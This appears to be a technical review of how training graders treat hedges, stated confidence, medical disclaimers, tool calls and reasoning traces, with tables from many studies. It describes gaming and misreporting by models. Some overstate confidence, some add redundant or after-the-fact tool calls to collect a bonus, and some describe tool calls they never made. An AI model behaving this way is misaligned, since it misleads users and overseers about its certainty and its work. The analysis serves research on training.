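When models predicted a person's income, changing their education made a badly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information, not that they are hiding social bias.

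These results show that explanations can be informative, but not that they stay informative when nobody grades them. The main comparison includes explanations written before the answer as well as after it, and the models' developers may have used graders that read explanations. A direct test would train a model with a checker that reads only the answer, and measure, before and after training, how well the explanations it writes after answering predict its behaviour.

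## Are caveats ignored or penalised?

An explanation written after the answer is under no direct optimization pressure only if the grader ignores it, but graders often respond to caveats. They may deduct or award points for a caveat, and they may treat a hedge ("I think it's 330") differently from a stated confidence ("80% sure") or a disclaimer ("I am not a doctor").

### Reward models and uncertain wording

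Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers about capital cities, phrased in 30 ways that language models commonly use. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, confident wording such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and uncertain wording scored −1.86.

This reward model penalised markers of both certainty and uncertainty, but uncertainty much more. Training against it would favour plain statements, which people read as confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confidently worded ones. When the wording was uncertain, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Dropping a hedge can therefore change what a user does even if the answer stays the same.

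The penalty may come partly from the people whose preferences trained the reward model. In four sets of preference data, uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When raters compared an uncertain text with a plain one, they preferred the uncertain text 9% less often. These differences are small, and the texts also differed in content, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because their content was worse.

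In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback used more uncertain than confident wording when asked to express their certainty, while models trained with it used more confident than uncertain wording. That fits a penalty on hedging, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the reward models that the developers used to train these models.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested the OpenAssistant model along with four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2. It compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", followed by the same answer. Ideally, a reward model would prefer the direct version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. All five preferred the direct version when the answer was wrong. Hedging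 the right answer lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

The hedge also makes the answer longer, and Fein and colleagues found that several of the recent reward models penalise wordiness. Length could explain part of the effect for those models, but not for the OpenAssistant model, which gives longer answers higher scores but still penalised the hedge.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity separately over hedged and direct answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, every reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher on questions where it got the ranking wrong. The reward models evidently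 had some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar effect with stated confidence. When it attached a high or a low confidence score to the same response, every reward model tested tended to give the high-confidence version a higher reward. It also found that language models trained with human feedback consistently overstated their confidence on five datasets.

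### Judges that mark down hedged answers

If a language-model judge is told to assess only whether an answer is correct, hedges should not affect its verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by having judges mark responses as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. GPT-4o had added common hedges to the responses, and human annotators checked that it had not changed more than it should.

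The table covers 844 right and 156 wrong answers by GPT-4, and gives the percentage that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
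| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

With GPT-4o as the grader, hedging would lower the acceptance rate by 19 points for right answers and 6.5 points for wrong ones. Even a model that hedged only when it was wrong would score lower, so training would make those hedges less frequent too. GPT-4 Turbo nearly ignored the hedges. It accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones, but among the wrong answers the difference was only about five responses.

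GPT-4 Turbo did penalise hedges in a second test, in which judges had to pick the correct one of two responses. It picked correctly 92.9% of the time when both were plain, 86.3% when only the correct one was hedged, and 91.4% when both were hedged. A hedge therefore does little harm when every response contains one.

The people who checked a sample of the same answers against the references were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Evidently people can ignore a hedge when checking correctness, even if raters choosing the better of two texts slightly disfavour it. Most of the judges penalised hedges, even though they were also checking correctness.

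All five judges are now several generations old, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to hedging. But later studies still find the bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job-interview answers, and every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276. Three attempts to correct the bias reduced the gap overall, but some models remained biased or became more so.

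The judge's instructions also affect how much it favours an assertive tone. Tapwal and colleagues made one of two summaries more assertive. This raised its chance of winning by 8 to 14 percentage points under a rubric-based prompt, but by at most 2 points when the judge had to collect evidence before scoring. A developer who wants a judge to ignore tone may therefore have more success changing the procedure than changing the model.

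### Why guessing pays

A rule-based checker that reads only the answer gives "330" the same score whether the model then states 10% or 99% confidence. The reward therefore doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately, and the same is true of any other text after the answer that the checker doesn't read.

Unlike a caveat, abstaining replaces the answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" always scores 0, so training favours guessing.

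A developer can discourage guessing by penalising errors more than abstentions. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. But the user still doesn't learn how likely a given answer is to be correct.

### Adding confidence to the score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 and score it along with the answer:

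$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. When the two are equal, the reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

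The table shows why the formula needs both parts, using a question where the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 90% confidence | 0.30 | −0.57 | −0.27 |
| Best guess, 30% confidence | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right-or-wrong reward gives the first two responses the same score. The Brier term alone favours a deliberately wrong answer, because the model can be certain that the answer is wrong. Only the combination of the two favours the honest guess. It still scores guessing above silence, by 0.09 to 0, but the guess now includes a caveat.

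Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and no KL penalty. Some runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and others used mathematics problems. They removed some of the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

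| Training data and test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

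The confidence term greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Under the right-or-wrong reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right, not because it described its uncertainty better. Its accuracy was 63%, and an error of 0.37 is expected at that accuracy from a model that reports complete certainty every time. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose.

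The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward never stated a confidence during training. Damani and colleagues asked for one only when testing it. Its calibration error on other datasets therefore rose as a side effect of training, presumably through shared weights. This result doesn't show what would happen to a confidence statement that the model kept writing during training but the checker didn't score.

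With the confidence term, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, then a short analysis of its uncertainty, then the confidence. Although the analysis follows the answer, it is under indirect pressure because it can still change the confidence that gets scored. The analysis helped somewhat, since the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers told the trained model to skip it. Asking the other model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

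The method's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. The method also trains the model to give its confidence as a number, which is easier to check against the truth than a hedge in a sentence.

### When vague wording earns reward

Some graders reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long image captions. A judge compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. Suppose the model calls a chair "red" when there is a 40% chance that it isn't. That produces 0.4 errors on average. Writing "red or orange" tells the reader less, but may produce almost no errors if the judge accepts it.

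To prevent this, the judge's instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear. A separate program also counts phrases such as "possibly", "looks like" and "A or B", and reduces the reward *R*:

$$R\leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\max(0,\,n-n_{\text{free}})}.$$

Here *n* is the number of hedging phrases and *n*<sub>free</sub> is the number allowed without penalty, which is one for every full 90 words. A 200-word caption is allowed two. If it contains five, it is three over the limit and keeps about 74% of its reward.

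The model trained with the judge's instructions alone, without this explicit penalty, wrote 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words, compared with 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty. The extra hedging brought little benefit to readers. Captions averaged 1.60 false claims and 0.76 missing facts without the penalty, compared with 1.52 and 0.80 with it. Because both models were trained, the comparison doesn't show whether training had increased hedging.

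The penalty is crude because the program only counts phrases. The judge can accept a hedge when the image is unclear, but a caption of a blurred photograph still loses reward if it has more hedges than the program allows, even when the doubts are honest. Both this grader and the reward models that score hedged answers lower respond to the wording itself. The Brier term avoids the problem by comparing the stated doubt with how often the answers turn out to be wrong.

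### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have become much rarer in some models' answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, compared models released between 2022 and 2025. They used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images. They submitted each item to each model three times between February and April 2025.

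A disclaimer counted only if the model explicitly stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor was not enough.

For text questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also differed widely among models from the same year, such as 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Successive versions of GPT-4o give a cleaner comparison, with the rate on mammograms falling from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

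Sharma and colleagues report that the share of all images for which models included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one.

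The narrow definition of a disclaimer also matters. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. They counted advice to see a professional as well as disclaimers, and 97% of the 908 replies gave such advice. Grok 3 included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but 89% of its replies in this study explicitly told the user to consult a professional, sometimes urgently. The two studies used different questions, but models may well have stopped saying that they aren't doctors while still advising people to see one.

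Disclaimers are still common in some settings. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of replies to text questions, including every such reply from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Only 28% of replies to questions with images had one.

A grader that penalises disclaimers could have caused the decline that Sharma and colleagues found, but so could several other changes. Developers may have removed disclaimers from the example answers used in fine-tuning, or rewritten their safety policies. Models that interpreted the images more accurately also tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so developers may have thought disclaimers were less necessary. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes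 Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, who suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users.

These causes can also work through the grader, for example if a company tells its judge to mark down boilerplate. Sharma and colleagues compared finished models whose training is not public, so we can't use their data to distinguish these possibilities. To do that, a developer would have to use the grader from training to score the same medical answers with and without the disclaimer, then check whether disclaimers became rarer during reinforcement learning or were already gone when it began.

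## What happens to tool calls when only the answer is graded

A tool call can change the answer, unlike a disclaimer written after it, so a grader that reads only the answer still puts indirect pressure on tool calls. In some training runs that pressure has nearly eliminated tool calls, and in others it has tripled them. The direction seems to depend mainly on whether the model answers better with its tools than without them at the start of training.

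### Three starting points and one reward

Hu and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, which takes images as well as text. The model could use Zoom, which enlarges part of an image, and Code, which runs Python. They prepared three sets of 2,000 example solutions for supervised fine-tuning. Every set had the same 500 solutions without tools, plus 750 that used Zoom and 750 that used Code. The tool-using solutions contained one call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The three sets had about the same total amount of text.

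They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then gave all three copies the same 32 GRPO updates, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives percentages over 6,431 test questions about images.

| Calls per example | Stage | Questions with a tool call | Accuracy, tools available | Accuracy, tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Before reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
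| One | After | 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Two or three | Before | 58.5 | 47.4 | 62.1 |
| Two or three | After | 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| Four or more | Before | 50.6 | 43.5 | 63.5 |
| Four or more | After | 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The three copies ended with nearly the same accuracy when tools were available. A developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed that one copy used a tool on three questions in four and another on about one in twenty. The third copy could still make long series of calls. On the few questions where it used tools, it averaged 6.3 calls, compared with 5.6 before.

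According to the selection rule, tool use becomes more common if outputs with a tool call succeed more often than outputs without one on the same question. The gap between accuracy with tools available and accuracy with tools removed is a rough proxy for that difference in success rates. Before reinforcement learning, the second copy's accuracy was 15 points lower with tools than without them, and the third's was 20 points lower. These were the copies that stopped using tools, the third more completely than the second.

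The rule explains the two declines better than the increase. The first copy came to use tools more, even though they made almost no difference to its accuracy on average. That average may hide differences between questions, since tools raised the copy's accuracy by 7 points on a set of questions about scientific charts and lowered it by 3 on a set of illustrated mathematics problems. The training questions also differed from the test questions.

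### Reasoning before each call

Fitting more calls into the same amount of text leaves less room to explain each one. The examples averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before each call in the first set, 302 in the second and 161 in the third. Hu and colleagues suspect that this made the later calls worse. In one case they describe, a model has to calculate a share of a company's revenue from a chart. It mistakes the revenue from one product generation, 540, for the year's total, so its code divides by the wrong number. A model trained on examples with longer reasoning first adds up the revenue from all four generations to get 815, and its code gives the right percentage.

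The three sets differ in the number of calls as well as the reasoning, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Hu and colleagues therefore kept only 320 solutions from the third set, the tool-using ones with the most reasoning per call. They repeated these examples to keep the total amount of fine-tuning text about the same, then applied the same reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning examples, all from the third set | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
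|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.2% |
| 320 chosen at random | 66.7% |
| 320 chosen at random, with a similar mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths | 68.4% |
| 320 with the most reasoning per call | 69.8% |

More than half of the improvement over the full set came with the mix of examples, which leaves only 1.4 points for the reasoning. A second experiment is better evidence that the reasoning matters. Hu and colleagues took a larger selection of 720 solutions and deleted roughly half of the text before each tool call, leaving the calls and answers unchanged. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 67.9% when the text was left intact.

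Longer reasoning did not stop the collapse of tool use at first. When Hu and colleagues extended training to 64 updates, the model fine-tuned on the full set went from using a tool on 60% of questions to 2% after 32 updates and 0.1% after 64. The model fine-tuned on the 320 selected solutions fell from 58% to 3% after 16 updates, then recovered to 19% by the end. After 32 updates, before most of that recovery, having tools raised this model's accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered the other model's by 2.7.

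The idealised rule does not allow such a reversal on any single question. If tool-free outputs start with a higher success rate, training raises both rates but preserves their order. The recovery could still happen across many questions, if calls first disappear on questions where they hurt and later spread on questions where they help. Or the shared weights may have carried improvements from one question to another. The recovery also comes from a single run, so it may not be typical.

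### Less harm from tools, but little more help

These results suggest that tools can affect answers without being called. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on four or more calls used a tool on only 2.2% of the questions in ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, yet having tools available lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points. For the calls alone to cause this drop, nearly every one would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A more plausible cause is the description of the tools in the prompt, which the model reads whether or not it calls a tool.

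To measure the two effects separately, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. Only Qwen3-VL had earlier training with this tool. The roughly 15,000 training questions were mostly about details in high-resolution images, and the reward depended only on the answer.

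At 21 checkpoints, the researchers tested each model with the tool and without it. If *W* is accuracy with the tool and *N* is accuracy without it, the change in *W* since the start of training splits into two parts:

$$\Delta W=\Delta N+\Delta(W-N).$$

The first part is improvement that the model shows even without the tool. The second is the change in what the tool adds.

| Model | With tool, before and after | Without tool, before and after | Change with tool | Change without tool | Change in what the tool adds |
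|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.9%, 65.4% | 48.4%, 63.4% | +23.4 | +15.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 61.2%, 74.2% | 53.0%, 69.3% | +13.0 | +16.3 | −3.3 |

To summarise all of training, Ma and colleagues add up the size of each part over all checkpoints. The tool's share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Negative values count the same as positive ones, so the 0.22 doesn't mean that better tool use supplied 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement. The tool still helped that model at the end of training, but less than at the start.

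When tested without the tool, copies trained without it scored 64.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% for copies trained with it. Having the tool during training made almost no difference to how well the models did without it.

Calling a tool can correct an answer that a model would otherwise get wrong, or spoil one it would otherwise get right. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL could answer alone, calling the tool led to a wrong answer 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% after. On questions it got wrong alone, calling the tool led to the right answer 9.7% of the time before training and 13.2% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-VL's rate of spoiled answers fell from 15.7% to 6.8%, and its rate of corrected answers went from 41.1% to 36.6%.

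As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which could hide better use of the tool. But the correction rate also rose little on questions that the model failed without the tool both before training and at the later checkpoint. One likely reason is that the model seldom makes a successful tool call on the hardest questions, so GRPO has little to reinforce.

Training made tool calls much less harmful even though only the answer was graded, but it did far less to teach the models to solve problems they couldn't solve without the tool.

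### Why some models call more and others stop

The same kind of reward has greatly increased tool use on text-only mathematics problems, where the tool was a Python interpreter. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to use the interpreter and then trained them with a reward for correct answers. On AIME competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

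Zeng and colleagues call this overuse. To test whether the extra calls were needed, they trained the models further with a small penalty of 0.05 points per call on correct answers. The table gives accuracy, then calls per problem.

| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 60.7%, 1.5 | 10.4%, 1.4 | 2.9%, 1.5 |
| 7B, outcome reward | 92.3%, 2.2 | 40.0%, 4.5 | 23.3%, 8.6 |
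| 7B, then penalty per call | 92.4%, 0.3 | 35.8%, 2.3 | 24.2%, 2.5 |
| 32B, original | 91.4%, 1.0 | 23.3%, 1.4 | 15.0%, 1.4 |
| 32B, outcome reward | 94.1%, 0.5 | 56.9%, 3.2 | 54.7%, 4.1 |
| 32B, then penalty per call | 94.9%, 0.1 | 59.2%, 1.5 | 53.3%, 1.7 |

Most of the calls were unnecessary by the end of training, since the penalty removed more than half of them with little loss of accuracy. They may still have been useful earlier in training. Accuracy rose along with the number of calls, as expected under the selection rule when answers that use tools succeed more often.

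Zeng and colleagues attribute the excess to the outcome reward, which doesn't penalise calls, so training favours a call even if it only slightly improves the chance of success. But an outcome reward doesn't always lead to overuse. It cut the larger model's calls on the easy GSM8K problems from 1.0 to 0.5 while more than doubling them on AIME. The smaller model's calls increased on both, perhaps because calling more often helped on hard problems and carried over to easy ones.

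They also report that tools lower accuracy on easy problems, by about 7 points on average for six leading models on GSM8K. This probably overstates the harm. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it at least half the time without tools, and selecting problems this way inflates the tool-free score.

By contrast, models graded only on the answer have often come to use image tools less. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an outcome-only run in which the reward kept rising while tool calls fell to zero. The paper attributes this to the risk in every call, since the model's code may fail to run or the tool may return something misleading. When the model can often answer from the original image, avoiding tools is safer than learning to use them.

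Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, saw similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with tools for zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing. When rewarded only for accuracy, the model often guessed from the original image. Occasionally it zoomed in once, without materially changing its answer. This is based on examples of the model's output, so it doesn't establish how rare the calls were.

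Dong and colleagues got a different result by first training the model to use the tools. For 200 updates, they rewarded only how the model handled the tools, for example by comparing the area it cropped with the area it should have cropped. For the next 200, they rewarded only the answer's correctness and format. Tool calls became more frequent during this second stage, although the reward no longer covered them.

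On scanned documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, the model scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 when training rewarded answers from the start and 58.1 when it rewarded tool use and answers together from the start. The order therefore mattered, and the model seems to have needed some skill with the tools before a reward for answers could encourage it to use them.

This also helps explain the contrast between images and mathematics. A Python interpreter does arithmetic that a language model often gets wrong, so even a model that uses it badly gains from it. A crop shows the model part of an image it has already seen, and a badly placed crop can leave out what the model needs.

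### Calls that run and results that get used

Counting tool calls doesn't show whether they ran or whether the model used the results. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge samples of tool use on two sets of illustrated mathematics problems, MathVista and WeMath. It assessed whether each call used a suitable tool with suitable inputs and, when a Code call succeeded, whether the model interpreted the result correctly and applied it. The table covers the copies fine-tuned on the full third set and on the 320 selected solutions.

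| Problems | Fine-tuning examples | Stage | Suitable calls | Code results used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | All 2,000 | Before reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| MathVista | All 2,000 | After | 21.5% | 41.9% |
| MathVista | Selected 320 | After | 35.5% | 71.3% |
| WeMath | All 2,000 | Before | 37.6% | 64.3% |
| WeMath | All 2,000 | After | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| WeMath | Selected 320 | After | 65.6% | 84.2% |

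After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on all 2,000 examples made tool calls on MathVista that were less suitable, but it used the results better. The reverse happened on WeMath. The outcome reward did not reliably improve either the suitability of the calls or the use of their results. However, the samples at each stage came from different questions, and a judge can mistake a plausible use of a result for a correct one.

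Ma and colleagues checked failures by hand. In 370 cases, Qwen2.5-VL got the answer wrong without the tool both before and after training, and was still wrong at the end of training with the tool available. It made no call in 271 of these cases. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. In the remaining 99 of the 370 cases, it did call the tool. The crop was wrong in 52 of them. In another 37, the crop showed what the model needed, but the answer was still wrong. In the last 10, the detail was still too small or unclear after zooming.

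A correct answer doesn't show that a tool call helped. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about half of the correct answers came with a crop of the region the question asked about. It also cites an experiment in which corrupting the images that tools returned hardly changed the models' answers. Text-only agents can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues' search agent gave correct answers that its searches had not found.

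A model can also describe a call it never made, and a checker that reads only the answer can't detect this. Someone who counts calls by reading the model's account would include the imaginary ones. Hu and colleagues avoid this by counting only calls the system tried to run.

### Paying for tool calls

Developers who want a model to keep using its tools can add a reward for doing so, but then the calls are graded too, and the effect depends heavily on the details of the reward. A common design gives a bonus when the model both calls a tool and answers correctly.

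Ma and colleagues tried a bonus of this kind, set at 0.1. With it, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool much more often, whether or not it needed help with the question. It corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. A copy trained without access to the tool hardly called it when given access in testing. For Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, all three kinds of training led to similar behaviour.

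Dong and colleagues found that a bonus for tool calls produced redundant calls. Their model often answered first and called the tool afterwards, which earned the bonus but meant the result could not affect the answer. When Mao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.2 to every correct answer accompanied by a tool call, they saw more pointless operations, such as displaying the unaltered image again.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a correct-answers-only bonus had the opposite effect. Their model writes code to manipulate images, and also acts as a judge of whether each resulting image helps with the question. The bonus is based on the share of calls that run and help:

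$$r_{\text{tool}}=1-\frac{n_{\text{failed}}+n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{calls}}}.$$

The tool-use reward has a weight of 0.2 and is added to the rewards for accuracy, format and consistency between reasoning and answer. When the model received this reward only for correct answers, the share of tool calls that failed to run rose to a peak of about 18%, and the model then almost stopped using tools. When it received the reward whether or not the answer was right, failures stayed rare and the model settled at about one call per question.

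Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to hard questions. If the model can't answer a question, it gets no bonus whether or not its code works, because the bonus requires a correct answer. This would explain the failures, but it doesn't directly explain the collapse, since the model still gets extra reward for using a tool when its answer is correct.

The selection rule could explain the collapse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time with a tool and 60% of the time without one, and 80% of its tool calls run and help, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

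| Reward | Average with a tool | Average without | Pressure on tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.50 | 0.60 | down |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 0.58 | 0.60 | down |
| Bonus whether or not the answer is correct | 0.66 | 0.60 | up |

If the bonus depends on a correct answer, the model earns it only half the time, too rarely to offset the tool's lower success rate. Failed calls would widen the gap in reward and make tool use decline faster. If the success rate were 55% instead of 50%, the same bonus would bring the average reward to 0.638 and tool use would spread. The conflicting results with correct-answers-only bonuses may therefore reflect how well each model used its tools at the start. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the bonus must be independent of correctness may not hold for every model.

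The last row of the table also shows the drawback of the independent bonus, which can encourage the model to use a tool that makes its answers worse. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with the multiplier at 0.2 and declined at higher values.

The bonus made the calls more useful. To check this without relying on the model's own judgment, Wang and colleagues had a much larger model examine the correct answers that involved tool-made images. The first column of numbers is average accuracy on three sets of questions about fine visual detail. The second covers only HR-Bench 8K, the set with the largest images, and gives the share of those correct answers that had at least one helpful image.

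| Training | Accuracy | Correct answers with a helpful image |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 53.1% |
| Tool reward not scaled by helpfulness | 78.1% | 9.8% |
| Model not shown the judge's verdicts | 77.8% | 15.7% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 4.6% |

Scaling the reward by helpfulness raised accuracy by just over a point but made helpful images about five times as common. A reward based on accuracy would barely have reflected the difference.

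Mao and colleagues instead decide before reinforcement learning which questions will carry a bonus for tool use. The model first attempts each question 16 times without tools. If it succeeds at most eight times, it gets eight more attempts with tools available. If at least two of these reach the right answer with a tool and at most one does so without, a correct answer that uses tools without errors earns a bonus of 0.5 in training. If exactly one attempt reaches the right answer with a tool, the bonus is 0.2. Questions that the model usually answers correctly without tools carry no bonus.

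This method in effect estimates the two success rates in the selection rule for each question, then gives a bonus for tool use only where tools have the higher rate. Compared with the uniform bonus, it reduced pointless operations and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks. However, the estimates stay fixed during training, so the model can keep receiving a bonus for using tools on questions it has since learned to answer without them.

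## Should the grader cover the reasoning as well?

Developers can reward sound reasoning the same way they reward useful tool calls, by letting the grader read it. Outcome rewards don't reliably produce correct, readable reasoning that the model uses, but developers can reward each of these properties directly. Yu and colleagues, for example, added rewards that made models' traces more useful with little or no loss of accuracy. But a model may learn to earn higher scores without reasoning any better, and a safety team learns less from a trace if training has rewarded the model for how the trace looks.

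### Checking each sentence against a passage

Some errors in reasoning are easy to define. If a question comes with a passage, every sentence of the reasoning should agree with it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found that small models often break this rule. They gave questions about news articles to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The articles supported 67% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning traces had no unsupported sentences.

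An unsupported sentence in the trace does no harm if the model ignores it. Nie and colleagues tested whether such sentences mattered, using cases where the answer was right but the trace contained one. For each case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the point the sentence got wrong, and kept the one that the model being tested failed most often. The model gave unsupported answers to 59% of the questions they kept, a figure inflated by that selection. Still, some of the sentences evidently reflected a real misreading of the article, which an outcome reward would have reinforced along with the right answer.

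In one training method, a small model built to detect unsupported statements checks every sentence of the trace. If the answer is wrong, every token scores −1. If the answer is right, each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one scores −1, before some penalties for repetition. The method also cuts a trace just before its first unsupported sentence and has the model being trained continue from there. If the original trace ends in a wrong answer and the new one in a right answer, their scores roughly cancel over the shared beginning, so the update falls mainly on the text after the cut.

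The table gives averages over five question sets. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

| Model | Training | Answers supported by the passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Outcome reward | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Sentence rewards, no second continuation | 67.2% | 54.3 |
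| DeepSeek 1.5B | Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Outcome reward | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Full method | 91.5% | 73.7 |

The full method did best on both measures, but the sentence scores alone barely changed how often the passage supported the smaller model's answers. Most of the full method's improvement on that measure depended on giving the model a second continuation to compare with the first. The grader still had to read the reasoning to decide where to cut it.

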